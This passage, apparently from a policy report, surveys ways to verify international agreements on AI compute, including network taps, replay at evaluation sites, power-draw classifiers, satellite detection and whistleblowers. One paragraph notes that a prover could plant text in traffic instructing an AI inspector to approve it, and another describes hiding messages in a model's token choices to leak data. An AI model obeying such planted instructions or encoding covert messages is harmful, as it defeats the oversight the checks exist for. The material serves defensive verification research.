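| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
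| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Harack and colleagues call approximate. They rest on deliberately difficult assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that a treaty might cover secret military computing. Pooled projects score well because a joint institution normally shows its members what it does with their money and chips. The rating for rules on data-centre computing, the subject of most proposals for limiting AI, changes from "no" to "yes" only if the hashing equipment and the neutral data centre both work and governments want to pay for them.

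### Following one request through Cankaya's design

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a similar system in more detail, for states that have no chip that they all trust. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Cankaya published it so that experts would point out its mistakes, and most sections end with open questions.

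The draft assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government working secretly with all its companies to break the rules, and the verifier is a government trying to steal the prover's models. The rules might allow only approved models and ban certain uses, such as fraud or covert propaganda. The hardest violation to catch is then using an approved model for a banned purpose. Counting operations would not reveal this, so Cankaya wants evidence that can identify each individual computation.

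Suppose a customer asks a model in a monitored data centre to summarise a contract. The request arrives by optical fibre at a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the summary goes back the same way. A network tap on the fibre copies all the traffic, including other customers' requests, file transfers and the operators' own commands. The tap's circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it. It divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes each group, without identifying where the customer's request begins or ends.

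Only the hashes leave the building, and the tap sends them without timestamps because a timestamp's last digits could hide a message. Instead, the prover and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. The prover keeps the readable traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of what each series of hashes represents, such as a reply to a customer or a file download.

Weeks later the verifier picks a random sample of hashes, which happens to include some from the contract request. It sends the challenge to an evaluation site, a guarded, isolated room inside the prover's facility. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the computation. At least three computers receive identical copies, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer hashes the traffic,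 reassembles the request and replays it to test whether the model produces the same summary. It then checks that the model is on the approved list and that the summary serves no banned purpose.

The site releases a result only if the computers agree. If they disagree, the two sides investigate. When everything is in order, the result can be as short as the list of hashes the verifier asked about. If the prover cannot supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the replay gives a different summary, the two sides also investigate, because the prover may have lied about the computation or a machine may have malfunctioned.

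As with sealed logs, checking a sample of the records is enough. About 3,000 checks without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of the records are false.

### Splitters, one-way links and cross-checks

Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for warhead inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides share only optical parts and enclosures, which contain no computing circuits. Each side supplies its own computers and uses the optical parts to watch the other's.

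The most important part is the splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory. When the verifier's tap sends out a hash, a splitter gives the prover an identical copy. The prover compares this copy with a hash of its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.

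The verifier's challenges travel over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover can add splitters on both sides of the link to look for light travelling the wrong way.

Outgoing messages need more care because the verifier's equipment could hide information in the exact timing or wavelength of its light. The prover's equipment converts each message into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light, at times the prover chooses. This removes the hidden information but also lets the prover change the message. Another splitter therefore returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's equipment, which compares it with the original.

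Replay requires powerful AI chips, which neither side can fully examine. In Cankaya's design, a small computer that the verifier trusts sends the customer's request to such a chip, then compares the chip's answer with the one the prover recorded. The chip never receives the recorded answer, so even a sabotaged chip cannot copy it and has to perform the computation to pass.

The evaluation site is inside the prover's facility so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. This is the main difference from Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre. A rival that intercepted an encrypted model on its way to a shared site could keep the copy and read it years later if it obtained the key. However, with a site in every facility, the two sides would have to guard many more rooms, and a failure in any of them could expose a model. Cankaya leaves open which arrangement governments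 would prefer. Each site might need only three racks of servers, so it would at least be easier to guard very strictly than a whole data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the evaluation site. Cankaya considers a data centre with 200,000 AI chips and a proof system from 2024 that takes about 803 seconds to prove one request to a model with 13 billion weights. If 100 of the chips only produced proofs, they could prove about 11,000 requests a day. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips. But nobody has yet shown how such proofs can efficiently reproduce the rounding of an ordinary AI chip.

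### What the verifier could learn from hashes and faults

The verifier receives hashes, verdicts and occasional faults, any of which could reveal something. A hash is safe only if the verifier cannot guess the data behind it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates how much text a hash has to cover. Chatbots often send each token to the customer in a separate message. If the rest of the message is predictable and the tap hashes every message separately, a verifier could hash the message with each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens, compare the results with the tap's hashes, and read the whole reply.

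Longer passages are harder to guess. The fastest specialised hashing chips could try about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month, enough to find almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" reveals at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, but a fault can reveal another. Suppose the verifier has secretly programmed its computer at the evaluation site to give a wrong result whenever a model uses a certain training method. The computers' results then differ and the site releases nothing, but the verifier can infer from the missing result that the prover uses the method. To limit such leaks, Cankaya proposes a fault budget, an agreed rate of faults above which the prover can demand an investigation.

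Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault, but a fault can carry more if the computer can choose when to cause it. A single fault among 1,000 challenges could fall in any of 1,000 places, so its position can convey about ten bits. That is a tiny fraction of the eight trillion bits in a one-terabyte model, but it is enough to identify one design out of 1,024. Cankaya warns that even a few bits can matter when the computer sending them has access to weights and customer data. Wiping the computers' memory between challenges would make it harder for them to plan when to cause a fault.

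### What the prover could smuggle past a tap

The prover might also hide messages in its own traffic, for example by running a forbidden computation and concealing the results in data that looks innocent. Cankaya and colleagues presented a gateway designed to prevent this at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world, where it would hash the traffic, as a tap does, and also change it.

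Network packets contain some numbers that the sender can choose freely. A computer can send one bit by choosing between port 5000 and port 5001, which adds up to about ten megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway therefore replaces such numbers with random ones. A side that controlled the random numbers could use them to send a message too, so each side commits to a number of its own, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which prevents anyone from signalling through small delays.

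The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so a cheating developer could steer those choices to encode a hidden message. Replay exposes most of this steering, but rounding differences can hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a leak of 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the prover controls every answer. Exact replay would nearly close the gap.

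Faked hardware failures are a much smaller problem. A data centre of that size would have about 96 genuine failures a day, and the point where each answer broke off could carry about 13 bits, for a total of roughly one kilobit a day.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,600 times as much. Their other figures are estimates. Similar equipment exists. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and other researchers have used a programmable switch to remove hidden messages at 100 gigabits a second. But nobody has combined these functions in a device designed to withstand two hostile governments.

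Cankaya's draft aims for a whole system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that can be installed in weeks or months with parts suppliers already sell. The draft does not show that the design can meet these goals, but the one detailed cost estimate is encouraging. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, but it leaves out the taps, the evaluation site and the guards.

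### Secret tests on secret models

An evaluation site may have to test a model for dangerous abilities as well as replay requests. The prover wants to hide the model and the verifier wants to hide the test, so each side has to accept something from the other that it cannot read.

The verifier worries that the prover will submit a harmless substitute. The taps hash the weights when the prover loads them into the data centre, so the site can check that the submitted file matches. The site can also give the model some real customer requests and compare its answers with the recorded ones, since a substitute would answer differently. These checks show that the submitted model is the one in use at the monitored data centre, but the prover may have others elsewhere.

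The prover, in turn, has to consider that the test may be a disguised attempt to steal the model. A program presented as a test of biology knowledge could return "pass" if a particular weight is positive and "fail" if it is negative. Repeating this for enough weights would reveal much of the model.

Harack and colleagues recommend an open testing system with secret test content. Both sides would read and approve the program that asks the questions and marks the answers, and the verifier would hide only the questions and the answer key. The verifier could commit to both before the prover submits the model, so that it could not rewrite them to learn about that model. After retiring a test, the verifier could reveal the questions, and the prover could check them against the commitment and look for tricks.

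The prover may also want some assurance before the test. Harack and colleagues suggest meta-evaluations, which check that a hidden test does what its owner claims. For example, a program approved by both sides could read the questions inside the site and confirm that they all concern biology. The site could also run the test on two public models, one with dangerous knowledge and one without, to see whether it distinguishes them. Harack and colleagues accept that such checks may never be perfect, and that developers can train their models to satisfy any public standard.

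The number of results also needs a limit. One pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit about the model, and a score from 0 to 200 reveals up to 7.7 bits. A verifier that ran 1,000 different pass-or-fail tests could learn up to 1,000 bits, even if every test followed the rules.

Checking some rules requires judgement, such as deciding whether an answer helped someone commit fraud. Cankaya proposes AI inspectors that read the traffic inside the site and report a verdict. One existing protocol allows its AI inspector only four replies (true, false, unsure or error), so each reply reveals at most two bits. But the prover could plant text in the traffic that instructs the inspector to approve it, and Cankaya lists resistance to this attack as an open problem.

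### Untested parts and human guards

Several parts of the design are still untested. Engineers do not know exactly what traffic flows in and out of an AI data centre, how to power the taps securely, or whether splitters will work reliably on the fastest links. An attacker could also build a copy of the system and practise on it in secret. Cankaya replies that a real attack would have to defeat every layer at once and leave no trace, because a government that wants to seem compliant must avoid being caught even once.

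A reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of the draft on the online forum LessWrong, objected that exact replay would not produce a match if any part of the software were unpredictable. The reader argued that developers would have to rebuild all their programs, and that honest ones would have a reason to move their work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya answered that common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions, which Cankaya had tested on several types of hardware. The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training.

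Training is also harder than inference to monitor with taps. The chips in a training run exchange so much data that the monitored area may have to include the entire cluster, or the taps may have to sample very fast internal links. Cankaya would begin with inference and test finished models until methods for training are ready. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the design that Cankaya reviewed, suggests that training in separate groups of chips that rarely communicate might make replay easier. This is speculation, and until someone tries it, the design offers much less assurance about how a model was made than about how people use it.

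The system also depends heavily on people. Guards and cameras would have to record who enters a data centre and what equipment they touch, while sensors check for radio and sound signals that might bypass the taps. Inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts. The prover has to trust that the inspectors are not spies, and Cankaya suggests using teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

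Physical barriers cannot stop every signal, so Cankaya aims to keep hidden channels out of the data centre below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out, but a 10,000-character plan for a cyberattack would take 80 seconds. The barriers would therefore protect much better against someone removing a secretly trained model than against someone secretly using one to produce short answers. To catch secret use, the verifier would have to account for the chips' working time, which Cankaya's draft covers only briefly.

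### Telling faults from violations

A check can fail because the prover cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case, and the failure alone does not show which. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every failure as a violation, but a prover who cheats can blame the equipment if the verifier excuses failures too easily.

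Suppose the site makes 10,000 checks a day and one in 1,000 fails for innocent reasons. The verifier then sees about ten innocent failures a day, and an eleventh caused by cheating would be hard to spot. Over 100 days, an honest prover would have about 1,000 failures, give or take about 30, so one extra failure a day would add 100 and stand out. But the verifier has to know the rate of innocent failures precisely, and a prover could inflate the measured rate by making its machines less reliable while the two sides measure it.

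Doubt about what caused a flag also weakens deterrence. In the earlier illustrative calculation, deterring the prover required at least a 25% chance of catching it. If checks flag 90% of violations but the verifier can prove cheating in only a fifth of those cases, the chance of punishment is 18%. Commenters on the LessWrong version made a similar objection, and one argued that a prover could deliberately stay within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them.

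Cankaya acknowledges the problem and proposes long testing to find the usual causes of false alarms. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending in a finding of either error or cheating. The draft does not specify the steps. Running the same data again would be a sensible start, because a random fault at the evaluation site is unlikely to happen twice. It would not help if the fault occurred during the original computation, since the wrong answer would already be in the record. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral party's computer inside the site could judge serious cases, or that a team of people could come to examine the data. People would be better at interpreting unusual evidence, but they would leave knowing any secrets they had seen.

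Another commenter raised the problem of undeclared compute, which Cankaya treats as outside the scope of the draft.

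## Evidence from power use, satellites and staff

The power chips draw, the heat data centres give off and what staff know about the work done there can all provide evidence without anyone reading the prover's data or code, even inside a sealed room. This evidence exposes fewer secrets than a replay and can sometimes reveal undeclared compute, but it is less precise.

### What a chip's power use shows

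Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it (inference). The model first processes the text. The training program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes twice as much work as the first step. This extra work gives training a pattern of energy use that inference lacks.

Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) looked for this pattern in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models and built a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time. They then spent five rounds disguising training runs and retraining the classifier on them. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training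 spread over several chips, even when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. The hardest disguises exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and detection of those fell to between 43% and 87%.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips doing permitted work would have about 300 wrongly flagged at any moment. A more basic problem is that the operator's software passes on the readings and could generate false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result holds only if new security hardware protects the readings from tampering.

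A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open models or did one of 25 other tasks. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

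Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. For three of the four, the classifier caught at least 99% of cases even though its training data included no examples of that kind. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect when the weights change. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer that used them would need more chips or more time.

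Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they might miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no such examples. The verifier records a chip's current while the chip does its declared work, and later flags any current that does not resemble the recording. In tests using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

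The check works only if the reference recording covers all the declared work and contains no prohibited training. If the recording leaves out some kind of declared work, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, and the verifier soon notices the mistake. If it contains prohibited training, the check can miss hidden training while staying silent during honest work, so nothing alerts the verifier to the problem. Kimpson compares this to the problem of proving that the template in a warhead inspection is genuine. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording. The recording also has to be spread over several days, because in one trial a check based on a single day's recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of honest work on other days. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent change of plan.

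A probe gives the verifier a record of electrical current without handing over the weights, data or code, though researchers have inferred parts of a model's design from similar signals. The prover has to let the verifier install the probe and trust that it only measures current, and the verifier has to be sure that nobody tampers with it.

Neither study with a probe shows that the method works on a large cluster. Each used one chip, and the model in Kimpson's tests had only 168 million weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre, where one large job runs alongside many smaller ones. Its method can detect training hidden in work declared as inference, but all of its power readings are simulated.

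### How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Verifying an agreement that limits compute also requires knowing how much work the chips did. Every operation uses energy, so a power meter could put an upper limit on the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how low that limit is. They assumed that the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work took place.

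A verifier cannot work out exactly how much computation a chip did from its energy use, because the energy per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of the number format. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An honest prover might have used the higher amount, so the verifier must accept a meter reading that high. If the declared work used only the lower amount, the prover could have used the remaining energy for undeclared work.

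Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. The hidden work, also as a share of capacity, has to stay below two limits:

- **Energy:** *h* × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26
- **Time:** (1 − *h*) × 2

In the first limit, 0.51 picojoules is the least energy a hidden operation could use, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle. The second limit includes a factor of 2 because hidden work could use an 8-bit format, which runs twice as fast. More declared work creates more uncertainty about energy but leaves less time for anything else. The two limits meet when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. Hidden work can then reach 1.16, because it can run at double speed for the remaining 58% of the time.

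The value of 1.16 means that, in the worst case, meter readings cannot rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of the chip's capacity over the whole period in its declared format. This is an upper bound because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of honest and cheating workloads that used the same energy, and hid work equal to 41% of capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

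Further knowledge or assumptions lower the bound. Each row of this table adds to the ones above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needed, from a replay on its own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in a language model that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
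| The chip was in use throughout, so its idle power is less uncertain | 0.059 |

Replay achieves the second figure only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the prover's chip, which affects the energy per operation. No method of checking the speed is ready for use, and without one the bound stays at about 1. The third row is based on measurements of two configurations of one layer of a language model, and other useful work might need less energy.

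All the measurements come from A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter, not from an outside meter. They also did not calculate a bound for a whole data centre. If 0.059 applied to one with 10,000 chips, it would leave room for the work of 590 of them, slightly more than the 500 left unexplained in the earlier example of accounting for chip time.

### Searching for undeclared sites

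Meters and probes help only where the verifier knows there are chips. To find chips it doesn't know about, the verifier can look for a data centre's heat and power use, trace chip sales or gather intelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* claims that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is detectable, mainly because of the cooling equipment it needs.

That many chips give off about 10 megawatts of heat but fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. The operator needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove the heat. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image. Smaller sites have less distinctive equipment:

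| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial buildings |

The claim is based on a test of a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the program was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The results also don't measure how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake.

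More importantly, the estimate assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can easily notice a site that draws 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of them far larger than 10 megawatts. The verifier also needs the power company's cooperation, which a government with something to hide could forbid, whereas satellites can observe a site without permission.

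Sales records show who bought chips more often than where the chips are. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large and visible sites. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That many chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000 each. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, the search would at least be limited to chips made before the agreement.

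Intelligence agencies might find sites that public research misses, because they can intercept messages, follow payments for chips and recruit insiders. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START expressly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and banned interference with that monitoring, as Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Intelligence agencies keep their abilities secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well they would detect hidden data centres.

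### Whistleblowers and interviews

A secret data centre needs people to build it, obtain the chips and keep them running, and any of these people could report it. A whistleblower can also reveal a false log or an undeclared computing job at a known site. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks, and therefore count whistleblowing as evidence for all four.

They propose narrow, unpublicised programmes. For example, an employee might use a secure channel to tell the verifier that a particular building holds undeclared chips, and the verifier could then ask to inspect it. The employee would not need to hand over weights or code, or speak to the press. The prover would still have to trust the verifier not to use the channel to recruit spies.

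Employees need a reason to risk reporting violations. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee who exposes a government's secret project may be in danger at home, so Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. By the same formula as for random samples of records, the chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 92% if 500 people know and about 10% if 20 do. If the government chooses its staff so carefully that each has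 only a 0.05% chance of reporting, the chance is only about 22% even with 500 people. A verifier would not know the real numbers. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed secret until people defected, shows that a large project does not always leak quickly.

Interviews can get information from people who would never volunteer it. Inspectors can question employees separately and look for contradictions in their answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that the employee's government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official in the room could also stop questions about trade secrets, but might frighten an employee who wanted to tell the truth.

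Interviews are less useful when people lie well. The CIA and the National Security Agency require staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these tests screen people reliably. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. But treating a weak signal as proof would punish honest people who were nervous.

### Why research is harder to check than large training runs

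Some proposed agreements would restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the compute they are still allowed. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring known AI organisations and five for checking how they use their chips. The other three are meant to stop capable models and technical knowledge from spreading, so they are more for prevention than verification.

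The first difficulty is that research can require very little computing power. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the methods. A cluster of that size is more than 1,000 times smaller than the sites satellites can detect, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all such clusters.

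Verifying a ban on research also takes more judgement than verifying a limit on training. A verifier can compare the number of operations in a training run with an agreed limit, but it has to understand an experiment to decide whether the experiment is forbidden. Even experts find it hard to predict what research will lead to. To decide, the verifier may need to see research plans, code and records of employees' computer activity, which are among the secrets developers guard most closely.

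Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only possible violations, much as an information barrier would. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Automating AI research could make secret projects harder to detect. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people now have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems, few enough for a verifier to watch or interview many of them. If AI systems took over the research, a secret project would need chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people could report it.

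Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. This need helps the verifier, because inspectors could review the training code on monitored clusters for new methods that the developer could not explain. A secret team could not use those clusters without risking discovery, though it could still use a hidden one.

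Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are the most effective ways to find covert projects. A ban on research would therefore depend heavily on evidence whose reliability nobody can measure in advance.

### Combining six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues respond to weaknesses like these by combining six layers of evidence:

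| Layer | What the verifier examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Security flaws and suppliers the verifier does not trust |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Unfinished technology that has to be secure against both sides |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, together with replay | Different workloads can produce the same readings |
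| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Few or very loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and other secret sources | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

In one proposal, each layer of verification is designed to cover all four checks, so any one layer could verify an agreement alone if it worked fully. The proposal uses satellite images as a supplement because they are less robust. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin soonest because they need no new technology.

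The value of several layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each catch 50% of violations. If their failures are independent, all three miss a violation with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. If they share one weakness and always fail together, they catch 50%, the same as a single layer.

Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose the prover has a 40% chance of finding a flaw that defeats all three layers, and that otherwise each layer independently catches five out of six violations. Each layer still catches 50% overall, but the three together catch only about 60%.

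Several of the six layers share weaknesses. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would give intelligence agencies fewer people to recruit. Network taps and physical sensors may both depend on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data. A flaw in a chip's security could let someone falsify both its signed records and its power readings, unless the verifier uses an outside probe.

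The overlap is greatest for undeclared sites, which have no taps or sensors, so the verifier would rely mostly on intelligence, staff and satellites. Six layers of verification at a declared site may therefore amount to only two or three at an undeclared one.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If three independent layers each raise a false alarm in 5% of inspections, at least one will do so in about 14% of inspections. If the verifier acted only when at least two layers agreed, that rate would fall to 0.7%. But if each layer catches half of all violations, this rule would also lower the chance of detection from 87.5% to 50%, the same as with a single layer.

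The verifier can avoid this choice by investigating further after a single alarm, in gradual steps like those Cankaya proposes for failed checks. Baker and colleagues suggest steps that begin with a request for an explanation and can go as far as temporarily shutting down the chips. An honest prover would then have to disclose more only when there was a specific doubt to settle.

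## A US-China agreement to declare large training runs

In August 2026, Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examined an imagined agreement that would need many of these methods at once. The United States and China would both keep developing AI, but each would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations and let the other side monitor it. A large run would break the agreement only if its developer kept it secret.

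An agreement to declare large training runs is less ambitious than a limit on training, since neither country has to give up a run. Its purpose is to prevent surprises. A government that cannot see what its rival is training may rush to expand its own programme in case the rival is about to pull ahead, and early warning makes that expensive precaution less necessary. Daley describes the agreement as a deliberately demanding test case and leaves out other countries for simplicity. A real agreement would need their help, because some of them host chips and cloud services that American or Chinese developers could use.

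### What each side would have to reveal

Laws in both countries would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive specified parts of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access to the site.

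| What the secretariat needs to know | Who has to reveal it | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, and where | Chipmakers and data centre operators | How fast the country could mobilise chips, and where it is short of them |
| When a large run will start | The developer | How often the developer trains a new model |
| How busy the chips are | Cloud companies and cluster operators | How often the machines fail |
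| How the chips are connected, and how much traffic they exchange | Cluster operators | How the developer organises its training |
| What happened at a suspicious site | The operator and its government | Whether the site does military or intelligence work |

Daley calls the discoveries in the last column "collateral inference". An analyst could make more such discoveries by combining the records with satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and chip shipments. The rival can also store the records, so a prover has to consider what future AI systems might extract from them.

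Some of this leakage is unavoidable because the agreement exists to tell a rival that a large run is coming, which reveals something about the pace of development. A treaty that banned large runs could in principle work with only a report that none had taken place. A warning agreement therefore requires less restraint than a ban but more disclosure about permitted work.

The weights, training data and code could stay with the developers, but both sides would have to trust the secretariat's staff and computers and the equipment that produced the records. A joint secretariat would also be unusual. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the number of parties to an arms control agreement best predicts who inspects, and in agreements between two states, the two have mostly inspected each other. Even with a trusted secretariat, complete records from known chips would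 not rule out undeclared compute or show what a declared model can do.

### How long a secret run takes

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers. The run then takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × number of chips) seconds.

To stop a secret run, the verifier has to find it, investigate and respond before the run ends. The prover can start just after a check, so the run can go undetected for the full gap between checks. The last column below assumes that investigation and response together take 14 days.

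| Chips | Length of the run | Longest gap between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 days | 565 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 275 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 15 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | No gap is short enough |

Quarterly inspections would leave plenty of time to stop a run on 10,000 chips. But a developer with 100,000 chips could finish three consecutive runs between inspections. With monthly inspections, a run on 100,000 chips that began on a random day would have about an even chance of having at least 14 days left when the inspectors arrived. A developer that knew the schedule would start just after one inspection and finish before the next.

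Ansari considers physical inspections feasible today but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) proposes relying mainly on continuous monitoring and using visits to investigate anomalies. Daley likewise wants chips to report on training runs in progress, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious ones. The arithmetic for clusters of 100,000 chips supports both proposals.

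Intelligence agencies may have more time to find a training run at a hidden site. If the site has to stay below 10,000 chips to avoid detection by satellite, a run there takes at least 289 days. Agencies could then search for months and still find the site before the run ended, unless several hidden sites shortened the run by working on the same model.

These times will shrink as compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would increase it tenfold in about 20 months. A developer that needed 289 days when the agreement began would then need 29. The agreement should therefore tie the frequency of checks to the compute at each site.

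The notice period for honest declarations matters too. If a government needs 90 days to prepare for a rival's new model, 30 days' notice before training starts gives it ample time when the run takes 289 days, but only 59 days when the run takes 29. Longer notice would help but would also reveal the developer's plans earlier, perhaps before they were final.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that familiar problems of verification make one another worse in AI. His argument has four steps:

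1. A state fears that monitoring will leak its secrets, so it restricts access.
2. Restricted access leaves the other state less certain that it is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of leaks.
4. Better analysis, especially with AI, detects more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data, which makes both states harder to satisfy.

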